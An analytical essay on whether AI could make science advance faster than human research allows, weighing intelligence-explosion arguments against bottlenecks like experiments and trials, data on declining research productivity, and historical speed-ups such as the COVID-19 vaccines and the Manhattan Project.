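# Can Scientific Progress Outrun the Pace of Human Research?

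## The claim that science need not keep to a human pace

Scientific progress is the growth of what people know about nature and what they can build with that knowledge. Forecasters often date a distant technology by extrapolating from its field's past rate of progress. Some of these forecasts put long healthy lives, the settlement of space, and molecular manufacturing centuries away. Molecular manufacturing, the strong sense of "nanotechnology", means building products by using programmable machines to place molecules in chosen positions. Since the early 1960s, a few mathematicians and philosophers have objected that such dates assume humans will keep doing the research. If machines take over much of the work, the past rate may be a poor guide.

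Heads of AI companies now base forecasts on this objection. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) doubt predictions of a cure for cancer, a doubled human lifespan, colonies in space, and a century of progress in the next decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Blekhman quotes this forecast in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* to dispute it.

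### What the forecasts measure

A year of progress is the advance a field would make in one calendar year at its present pace. The speed-up factor in these claims is the number of years of progress the field makes in one calendar year, so a century of progress in a decade means a speed-up factor of 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates this factor by replaying the years since 1925 at ten times the speed. In this replay, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

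Two forecasters who agree about how hard a technology is can still disagree widely about when it will arrive if they expect research to speed up by different factors. Suppose the technology is 200 years away at the present pace of research, and that pace continues for another 10 years before it speeds up. If research then goes 10 times as fast, the remaining 190 years of progress take 19 years, and the technology arrives in 29 years. If research goes only twice as fast, the remaining progress takes 95 years, and the technology arrives in 105 years.

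Research input is the total research work that people and machines do in a period, measured in equivalents of human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts the machine share in much this way, as the number of remote human researchers who would make an equal contribution. Input is easy to mistake for progress. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has described the achievement as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year" (also quoted by Blekhman). Taken at face value, that figure measures labour, and biology as a whole did not make anything close to a billion years of progress in that year.

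A common reason for the gap is a bottleneck, a research task that stays slow or scarce while others speed up and so limits overall progress. A drug that needs six years of trials cannot reach patients in under six years, however quickly chemists find the molecule.

### The argument, step by step

With those terms the basic argument is short.

1. Discoveries come from research work.
2. How much research work gets done, and how good it is, depends on how many minds do it, how fast they think and how able they are.
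3. Machines could exceed human minds in number, speed and ability.
4. So a date extrapolated from human science is not a lower bound. The discovery could come sooner.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't specify how much faster science could go or in which fields, and it would hold even if machines only doubled the pace. People often add a much stronger claim, that machine researchers would quickly develop every technology we can now foresee. That claim needs the further premise that a shortage of thinking is what limits progress in every field that matters. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, and the people who first made the case spent little time on it.

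I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the reasoning in two publications. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that had no more potential than a small lizard. With many times the money, they could probably match a human baby, and for slightly more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good then expected "an explosive development in science", and defined "explosive" in a note as far faster than ever before in any science. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

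The better-known version came three years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its central passage, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reproduces in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both of Good's dates proved wrong, which suggests that he underestimated how hard the machine would be to build but leaves open what would follow once somebody had built it. The 1965 passage is about machines improving machines; Good's extension of the idea to medicine and the rest of science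 comes from 1962 and takes up only a couple of sentences.

Vinge gave a reason to think the speed-up could be very large. Animals solve problems little faster than natural selection does, because selection has to try each solution out in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials much faster still would open a comparable gap over humans, and that developments once thought to be "a million years" off, if they ever came, would likely arrive within the next century. One weakness in the analogy is that a mental trial is only as good as the knowledge it draws on, whereas natural selection, though slow, tests solutions against the real world and needs no prior knowledge of it.

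Vinge also distinguished speed from ability. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equal to a human one but running faster. A dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. A forecast that only multiplies researchers and speeds them up therefore leaves out greater ability, which may be the most important factor and which nobody knows how to quantify. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left.

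The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the strong claim most plainly in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. He thought the first one would probably "speedily" produce every technology that people can already foresee, including space travel, self-reproducing interstellar probes, and the elimination of ageing and disease. Bostrom lists these three as applications of mature molecular manufacturing, so they are not independent predictions. If molecular manufacturing turned out to be impossible or very slow to build, space travel and the end of ageing would need some other route.

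The support for all this is thin, as Bostrom more or less granted when he called the paper a "cartoonish sketch". It infers that progress would be fast in every field because superintelligence would be better at research, but gives no estimate of how long the experiments would take. Bostrom warned readers against predicting the arrival of superintelligence by extrapolating from earlier technological breakthroughs. That is fair, but anyone who sets the historical record aside can't then use it as evidence that progress would be fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) still expects superintelligence to accelerate biology and medicine enormously, to the point of therapies that restore youthful vigour to the old.

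### Possible, discovered, used

Forecasts like these tend to conflate three questions: whether a technology is physically possible, how soon somebody could find out how to make it, and how soon people would put it to use.

Physics can sometimes show whether a technology is possible long before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose work founded the study of molecular manufacturing, uses the term exploratory engineering for working out designs for machines that physical law allows but nobody can yet build. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) regards this as arguably the best method available for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible. He also conjectures that, provided research does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture gives no date, and Bostrom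 points out that it could be false if some physically possible technology is so difficult that even endless effort would never achieve it.

An earlier statement shows how easily a claim that something is possible can merge with a claim about when it will happen. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a "Technology Postulate", which held that if civilisation survives, several items on a list will be feasible within 70 years. The list includes unlimited lifespan, the start of galactic colonisation and Drexler's nanotechnology. Bostrom described the 70-year figure as somewhat arbitrary. The essay also reported preliminary studies that found strong nanotechnology compatible with known physics, and concluded that "the only problem" left was bootstrapping, because the first nanomachines are hard to make without nanomechanical tools. The word "only" understates the difficulty,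 because even if a better mind might see a shorter route through the sequence of tools, somebody still has to build each tool before using it to make the next.

Bostrom notes that gaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, gives the example of housing, where builders have known for decades how to build better homes, but homes cost more than ever because the obstacle is political will. For someone who is already old, when a discovery about ageing is made matters much less than when a doctor can prescribe the treatment.

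### The case against a large speed-up

Opponents argue that research involves more than thinking. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says thinking is "maybe even a small part" of science. He coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. No one, however clever, could work out how cells age by reading everything published so far, because the measurements that would decide between the hypotheses do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation does not fully remove the delay, since a scientist who wants to trust a simulated cell has to compare it with a real one, at the real one's pace.

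*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This is what one would expect if ideas had become easy to produce but were still hard to test. However, the figures are self-reports about present tools, and they provide little evidence of how far a more capable system could cut the number of tests a question needs.

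Institutions also cause delays. Teslo, who writes about clinical-trial policy, expects regulation and slow trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, because spending on faster preclinical research does not speed up either. An employee of an AI laboratory replied over dinner that AI would soon be persuasive enough to deal with the politics. If so, it could shorten an approval process or change a law, but a trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years.

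A field can also produce more papers without making more progress. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the production-progress paradox, and they worry that AI will increase the number of papers while progress slows. Smith (2026), an optimist, recalls in *A golden age of science is coming* that serious researchers recently thought science was in decline because the easy discoveries had been made. If either concern is right, the extrapolated dates could also be too early.

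The oldest objection is in a note that an editor of the volume added at the end of Good's 1962 chapter. The editor suggested that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little headway for a long time. The example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had achieved nothing decisive in decades. The example is odd but instructive, because there was probably nothing to find, and more intelligence would not have changed that.

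The modest version of the original claim survives, and Kelly accepts it, granting that a superhuman AI "can accelerate the process of science". He objects to a scenario in which a new AI invents advanced nanotechnology within days. An experiment that takes two years rules that out, but it does not rule out a century of progress in a decade, because a decade has room for five such experiments in a row and any number side by side. Whether five in a row would be enough depends on the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that the speed-up would be uneven: greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree about how much of the work in a given field can go faster, and one can try to estimate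 that share.

### How to judge a forecast

An estimate for a particular technology takes six steps.

1. Measure how fast the field advances now. Everything later multiplies this number, and the choice of measure can decide the answer in advance, as it may when the inventor Ray Kurzweil extends past growth curves into the future.
2. Look for precedents: cases in which people sped up research by adding staff, money or instruments, and the factor they achieved.
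3. Calculate the limits. Divide the field's work into tasks that machines could speed up and tasks that would stay slow, and work out the largest speed-up factor the slow ones allow. Amodei's own list of things that intelligence cannot hurry is a useful place to begin.
4. Project the research input, meaning how much work machines could add and by when.
5. Check the result against what AI has done so far, both where a computer can test an idea and where only a laboratory or a clinic can.
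6. Apply the result to one technology at a time, with separate answers for whether it is possible, when somebody might discover how to make it and when people might use it.

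## Measuring how fast science advances now

Discoveries have no natural unit, so people measure the pace of science indirectly, using things such as papers, patents, economic growth, or wheat yields. How much progress happens in a year therefore depends on the measure. By most measures, a century of progress in a decade would be a huge break with the recent past, but by one of them, the semiconductor industry came close to that pace for over forty years.

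### Papers and patents

The simplest measure is the number of publications. Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the statistical study of science in the 1950s and 1960s, proposed that the scientific literature grows exponentially. He expected this growth to flatten eventually into an S-shaped curve, because people and money are limited. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted growth curves to four large databases and found that the literature has grown by 4.1% a year overall, doubling every 17.3 years.

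An earlier study with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), counted the older works that recent papers cite. One of its fits puts growth at about 0.3% a year until the 1750s, 3% until the late 1920s and 9% until about 2002. These rates suggest acceleration, but the count probably exaggerates recent growth because it leaves out old papers that nobody cites any more.

Counting papers gives a routine follow-up the same weight as the paper on the structure of DNA. The count also rises when universities reward publishing, and AI can now write papers. It may not measure output, since some economists use the number of medical papers as a measure of research input.

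Patents are closer to useful inventions, but they are legal documents, and a change in the law can alter what firms file even if they invent just as well as before. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) lists a change in US patent law among the reasons to distrust a reported decline in disruptive patents, and finds that the number of highly disruptive ones has risen since 1980.

### Growth per researcher

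Economists usually gauge scientific progress by total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns labour, capital and land into goods and services. It rises mainly because research produces ideas that everyone can use. A rougher measure is income per person. Ritter (2026) reports in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that US income per person grew by about 2.5% a year from 1948 to 1973, 2% from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4% since 2000. The number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

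Research productivity is the rate of advance divided by the research input that produced it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it by rearranging a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They usually calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. They then tested an assumption built into many models of economic growth, that research productivity stays constant. If it did, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. In almost every case they examined, research input rose steeply but growth did not.

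| Field and period | Research input rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (seed research) | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 (seed research) | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs approved, 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Years of life saved from cancer, 1975–2006 (clinical trials) | 14 | 5 |
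| Years of life saved from heart disease, 1968–2011 (clinical trials) | 24 | 25 |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate held steady, but by 2014 maintaining it took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as relevant research. For chips, it ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, depending on how the calculation treats conglomerates and firms with other lines of business. For cancer, the fall is only a factor of 1.2 if all publications count as research input, rather than clinical trials alone. For cotton, research productivity rises by 1.3% a year instead of falling if research on pests and weeds is included. The figure for the whole economy is the least reliable, because productivity growth also reflects how well an economy allocates its resources,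 and the input leaves out research done abroad.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, raises a more basic objection by questioning why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, remarking that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For chips, research productivity fell sharply if measured by percentage growth in transistors per chip, but rose sharply if measured by the number of transistors added. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Research rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip at the end as at the start.

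The objection has less force in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life rather than percentages and still found that research productivity fell. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. Some of the saving surely came from other causes, such as less smoking, but that applies to both years.

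Research productivity across the economy has halved about every 13 years, a figure that *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) repeats in its review of the controversy. A large speed-up would therefore take much more research input than it might seem. Suppose productivity halves because each advance makes the next one harder. A century's worth of progress would then halve it between seven and eight times, to about one two-hundredth of today's level. Advancing ten times as fast as today at that point would take about 2,000 times today's research input. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data and assumes that machines' research productivity would decline as much as humans'.

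### Why each researcher achieves less

One explanation is that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. Another is what the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, Bloom's co-author) calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it, so as knowledge accumulates, they train for longer and have less of their careers left for research. They can shorten the training by specialising, but then each project needs a larger team. Consistent with this, Benjamin Jones reported in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing.

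Ritter points out that the number of researchers has grown a great deal, even after discounting for longer training. The extra years of study therefore can't explain the whole decline. The White House's science office appears to blame a third cause, the way universities and funding agencies work.

These explanations have different consequences for AI. If the main obstacle is the time a human needs to learn a field, a machine already trained on the literature could avoid much of that delay. If the easy discoveries have run out, the remaining problems are harder for machines too, and speed helps only to the extent that more thinking can solve them.

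### The dispute over disruptiveness

Some researchers have tried to measure how far a paper changes its field. They use the CD index (C for consolidating, D for disruptive), which works from later citations. Take a paper and collect the works from the next five years that cite it or anything in its reference list. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the references. Then

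CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A score of 1 means later authors cite the paper but nothing it built on. A score of −1 means they always cite it together with its sources. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure, which built on existing theorems, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant.

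In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) applied the index to 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patent scores also fell steeply, and the titles of papers and patents used a narrower range of words. The finding came up in US Congressional hearings, and White House officials cited it in speeches.

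Critics found that if a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the paper gets a perfect 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that a bug in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the original charts, although the averages still included them. When they left these papers out, the decline almost disappeared. The decline in patents shrank substantially. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents with no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such gaps are more common in older records, so better record-keeping would look like declining disruptiveness.

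*Nature* published the critique, with a reply, on 12 August 2026, about three years after the critics submitted it. By then its title said only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, went further in its announcement, saying that almost the entire decline disappears.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) argued in a preprint of their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, that the critics had used a worse database. About a fifth of the critics' entries that they could match to another database were not research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in the database behind the original study, and 45 of those had their references correctly recorded there. Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model, which allows for papers without references, on the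 original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They say this drop is as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, a comparison that INSEAD, the business school where Park works, repeated when it announced the reply.

But 0.082 is less than a quarter of the raw fall in the physical sciences and about a sixth of that in the social sciences. The comparison is rough, because the model also adjusts for changes in how authors cite. Still, the defenders' own figures support the existence of a decline better than they support its reported size.

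Citation inflation is a separate problem. As researchers publish more and list more references, a later paper that cites a given work is more likely to also cite one of that work's sources. This raises B and lowers the score, even if the work is just as original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, concluded that the index falls over time for reasons like this, and *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) accepts the criticism and adjusts for it. According to The Economist, Petersen's reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Defenders answer that the steepest fall came decades earlier.

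The defenders can also point to many other studies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 105, most of which report a decline. Its team includes all three people who wrote the 2023 paper. Many of the studies use citation indices and may share the same faults, so the total is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies that avoid citations are more useful. One, based on the text of US patents, found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others cover car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, which seem to be weak evidence about the pace of physics.

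In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) doubt that the index measures innovation. Using data from another study, they ranked countries by their share of papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China was 66th with 26.9%. They suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small, poorly funded research systems. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026), who work on research policy, decline to say which side is right. They note that the original data came partly from a database the original researchers were not allowed to share, which made the dispute much harder to resolve.

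A forecast of the pace of science doesn't depend much on who is right. Average disruptiveness can fall while the number of breakthroughs each year holds steady, if the number of ordinary papers keeps growing. Park and colleagues did indeed find that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. If missing references inflated the early counts, the true number may have risen. Neither reading implies that breakthroughs are less frequent now, though each takes far more research than it once did.

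### Does the pace double every decade?

Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that progress has been accelerating all along. In his account, each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, and when one method runs out, another replaces it. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so he expected 25 years to bring as much progress as a century would at the 2001 rate.

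The sum works only if the first decade already runs at double speed. Ten years at twice the starting rate give 20 years of progress, ten more at four times the rate give 40, and five at eight times give another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25. But if the rate starts at its 2001 level and doubles smoothly every ten years, 100 years of progress takes about 30 years. Kurzweil's best-known figure, 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, seems to rest on the same assumption of a doubled starting rate, since smooth doubling gives about 14,800. He also thought that the acceleration was itself accelerating, which would account for some of the difference.

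If the pace of progress had doubled every decade, it would now be about six times what it was in 2001, almost 26 years ago. Had growth in American income per person kept up, it would have risen from about 2% a year to 12%, but it slowed to 1.4%. Gains in life expectancy have not sped up either. In the United States, life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950, according to Bloom and colleagues. Women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840, through the arrival of antibiotics, computers and molecular biology.

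Two measures do show something like Kurzweil's pattern. Publications double about every 17 years, so if papers were equivalent to progress, a century of progress at today's rate would take about 40 years. Computing fits the pattern far better. In Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every year by 2001. Much of his case comes from computing, where the quantity itself grows exponentially. To extend the pattern to technology in general, he relied on the shrinking intervals between "paradigm shifts", but different people would list different shifts. Recent events are also easier to remember, which makes them look more numerous than old ones.

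None of this rules out a future acceleration. Most of these series end before AI did a noticeable share of research, so they measure progress made mostly by humans. But they are evidence against the idea that science was already accelerating according to some law. A forecast of much faster progress therefore depends on a new cause, which would have to be AI.

### A century in a decade, by each yardstick

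To compare the yardsticks, take the recent pace of each, run it for a hundred years, and squeeze the result into ten.

| Yardstick | Recent pace | A century of progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Today's annual number | Ten times as many papers a year |
| Highly disruptive papers | Roughly constant number a year | Ten times as many a year |
| US income per person | 1.4% growth a year | Fourfold rise, or about 15% a year |
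| Crop yields | About 1.5% growth a year | More than fourfold rise |
| New drugs | Little trend in approvals | Ten times as many approvals a year |
| US life expectancy | 1.8 years per decade | 18 more years of life |
| Transistors per chip, in doublings | One doubling every two years | Fifty doublings, about a quadrillion-fold |
| Transistors per chip, in number added | The number added this year | About 42 times as many, which Moore's law delivers in 11 years |

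The last two rows describe the same chips. If a year of progress means half a doubling, achieving a century of progress in ten years is close to absurd, because transistors were already approaching the size of a few atoms. If it means adding as many transistors as engineers added in the starting year, the industry has made nearly a century of progress in each decade since 1971 with human researchers alone. A forecaster who predicts a tenfold speed-up without specifying the measure could mean either.

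A century of progress at the pace since 1950 would add 18 years to American life expectancy, a very large gain but far short of doubling it. Anyone who expects a century of progress to double lifespans is assuming that research would do more than continue this trend, for example by slowing ageing.

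## How much human research has been sped up before

These measures average over whole fields. People have finished individual projects several times faster than usual without any advanced AI, so the ordinary pace of research is not a fixed limit. They have also spent heavily on problems that took decades longer than they hoped.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The mumps vaccine took about four years to develop, the fastest of any vaccine before 2020. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of the COVID-19 vaccines, gives 15 years for rotavirus and 28 for chickenpox. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and the one from Pfizer and BioNTech each took about eleven months. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs cells to make a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

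| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle their design |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes its first batch for trials |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme |
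| 27 July | Pfizer begins its large (phase 3) trial |
| 8 November | Independent experts find that Pfizer's vaccine works |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies for emergency authorisation in the US |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 11 December | The US authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 18 December | The US authorises Moderna's vaccine |

Moderna had its COVID-19 vaccine design ready two days after the virus's genetic sequence was released, according to the company's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020). US authorisation came 340 days later, so a machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days.

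Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* counts 326 days from the sequence to the first authorisation, which fits the British date. That is about 4.5 times as fast as the mumps vaccine, and about 11 times as fast as the ten years or more that *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* gives as normal. The smaller figure is the fairer guide to how much faster people can go, because it compares one record with another. Ordinary projects often take ten years partly because nobody is in a hurry to pay for the next step.

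Both figures also leave out most of the research. Biologists discovered mRNA in 1961, and French scientists made the first mRNA vaccines in 1993, according to *How Did We Get Here*. Engineers had spent decades developing the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. Work on two related viruses, SARS and MERS, had already identified the spike protein as the target. Moderna had taken nine other vaccines against infectious diseases into trials and had a factory running. Counting from 1993, the vaccines took 27 years to develop.

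In 2020, the vaccine companies stopped waiting for one step to finish before starting the next. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that they combined or overlapped trial phases, and that some ran animal studies alongside human trials. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been worthless. The government took on much of this risk, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020.

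It also backed six candidates at once. Only about a third of the infectious-disease vaccines that enter trials reach the public. If each of the six had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success would have been about 91%. The real figure was probably lower, because all six targeted the spike protein and a mistake about it could have made them all fail.

Some waits remained. Volunteers needed two doses, 21 days apart for Pfizer's vaccine and 28 for Moderna's. Researchers then had to wait for roughly 100 to 200 volunteers in each large trial to catch the virus, because nobody infected them on purpose. Doubling the number of volunteers halves this wait, but recruiting tens of thousands of people took months. The US drug regulator, the FDA, also wanted two months of safety data on at least half the volunteers.

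Because these waits overlapped, shortening one did not always help. Pfizer had planned to look at its results after 32 infections. It raised the minimum to 62 after discussions with the FDA, and Fortune (2020) reported that the company paused the testing of volunteers' samples in the meantime. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) reported 94 cases at the first analysis. An earlier look might have revealed the good results sooner, but Asterisk argues that the safety requirement would probably have kept the trials going until November anyway.

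CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, estimates that the existing system would have needed at least 250 to 300 days. Going faster would have required a different kind of trial. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* describes a March 2020 proposal to replace the large trial with one in which doctors deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus. One or two hundred volunteers might have been enough to show within weeks that a vaccine worked. But preparing a suitable strain could have taken months, and results from healthy young volunteers might not have applied to older people. Regulators were unwilling to approve a vaccine on that basis.

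Knowledge gathered before an emergency can also remove a delay that money can't remove during one. Researchers already know which immune responses are associated with protection from flu, so they can check an updated vaccine by measuring those responses in a small number of people. Nobody had established the equivalent for COVID-19 in 2020.

### The atomic bomb and the human genome

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, tested its first bomb in July 1945. The army had run the project for about three years by then. Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so the project tried several at once, building plants to separate uranium in three ways and reactors to make plutonium. It cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

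The duplication proved useful in 1944, when measurements showed that the simplest bomb design, firing one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. Los Alamos then reorganised around a harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943. There was no earlier bomb to compare with, so we can't calculate a speed-up factor. Germany's project started from the same discovery with far fewer people and much less money, and it had no working reactor by the end of the war. This suggests that the extra people and money sped up the work, but Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists, which may explain part of the difference.

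The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. Its leaders declared the work complete in April 2003, two years early, after competition from a private company, Celera. About 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't handle, and researchers did not fill the gaps until 2022.

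The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, which was a small speedup. Better instruments brought a larger one afterwards. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell roughly 200,000-fold, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months on average. Approvals of new drugs did not rise nearly as much, because biologists still had to find out what the genes did and doctors still had to test treatments on patients.

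### Cancer and fusion

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled within five years, but the US cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke.

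In 1971, researchers did not know what went wrong in cells to cause most cancers. Many suspected viruses, and the National Cancer Institute paid for a large search for them. In 1976, a team in San Francisco showed that healthy birds carry a gene closely related to a cancer gene in a chicken virus, which suggested that cancer could arise from damage to a cell's own genes. Imatinib, one of the first drugs to target the effects of such damage, was approved in 2001. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases, each needing its own slow trials.

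The money paid for much of the biological research behind the later drugs. Doctors also made great progress against childhood leukaemia, where they already had drugs that worked temporarily and could try them in new combinations. Five-year survival for the most common type rose from about 10% in the 1960s to about 90%, but this also took decades.

Controlled fusion would produce power by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Physicists understood the reaction by 1950, and the hydrogen bomb released its energy in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station runs on it. The difficulty is holding the fuel together at more than 100 million degrees. New machines revealed instabilities that theorists had not expected. Engineers needed those results to design the next machine, which might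 take a decade to build. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is not due to start its full fusion experiments until 2039.

In December 2022 an American laser laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers put into it, though running the lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the pellet released.

Fusion is also a less clear example of concentrated effort than cancer. In 1976 US planners thought maximum funding could produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990. Congress never provided that funding, and the budget later fell below the lowest option in the plan, so nobody knows whether maximum funding would have worked.

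### What the successes had in common

People who want to show how fast research can go usually cite the COVID-19 vaccines or the atomic bomb. These examples are subject to a selection effect because people cite them for having succeeded. A few successes are enough to show that research can go faster than usual, but they don't show how often extra effort succeeds. Estimating that would require choosing projects by how much effort people put in at the start, regardless of outcome, and counting how many succeeded.

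Any count of efforts to speed up human research should include the search for an HIV vaccine. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades of research have not produced one that works well enough to approve. Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine developers knew from the start that the immune system could defeat that virus. By contrast, almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, and it mutates very quickly.

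The fast projects had few serial steps (experiments that each depend on the result of the last), or short ones. They also started from a known principle and had a clear test of success.

| Project | Known at the start | Test of success | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | How to make mRNA vaccines, and the target | Fewer infections within months | A few short trial phases |
| Atomic bomb | Fission, and probably a chain reaction | An explosion | Few, with rival methods side by side |
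| Human genome | How to read DNA | Share of letters read correctly | Few, since laboratories can read pieces in parallel |
| Cancer | Little about the causes | Survival over years | Many, for many diseases |
| Fusion | The reaction, but not how to contain it | More energy out than in | Many, each needing a new machine |

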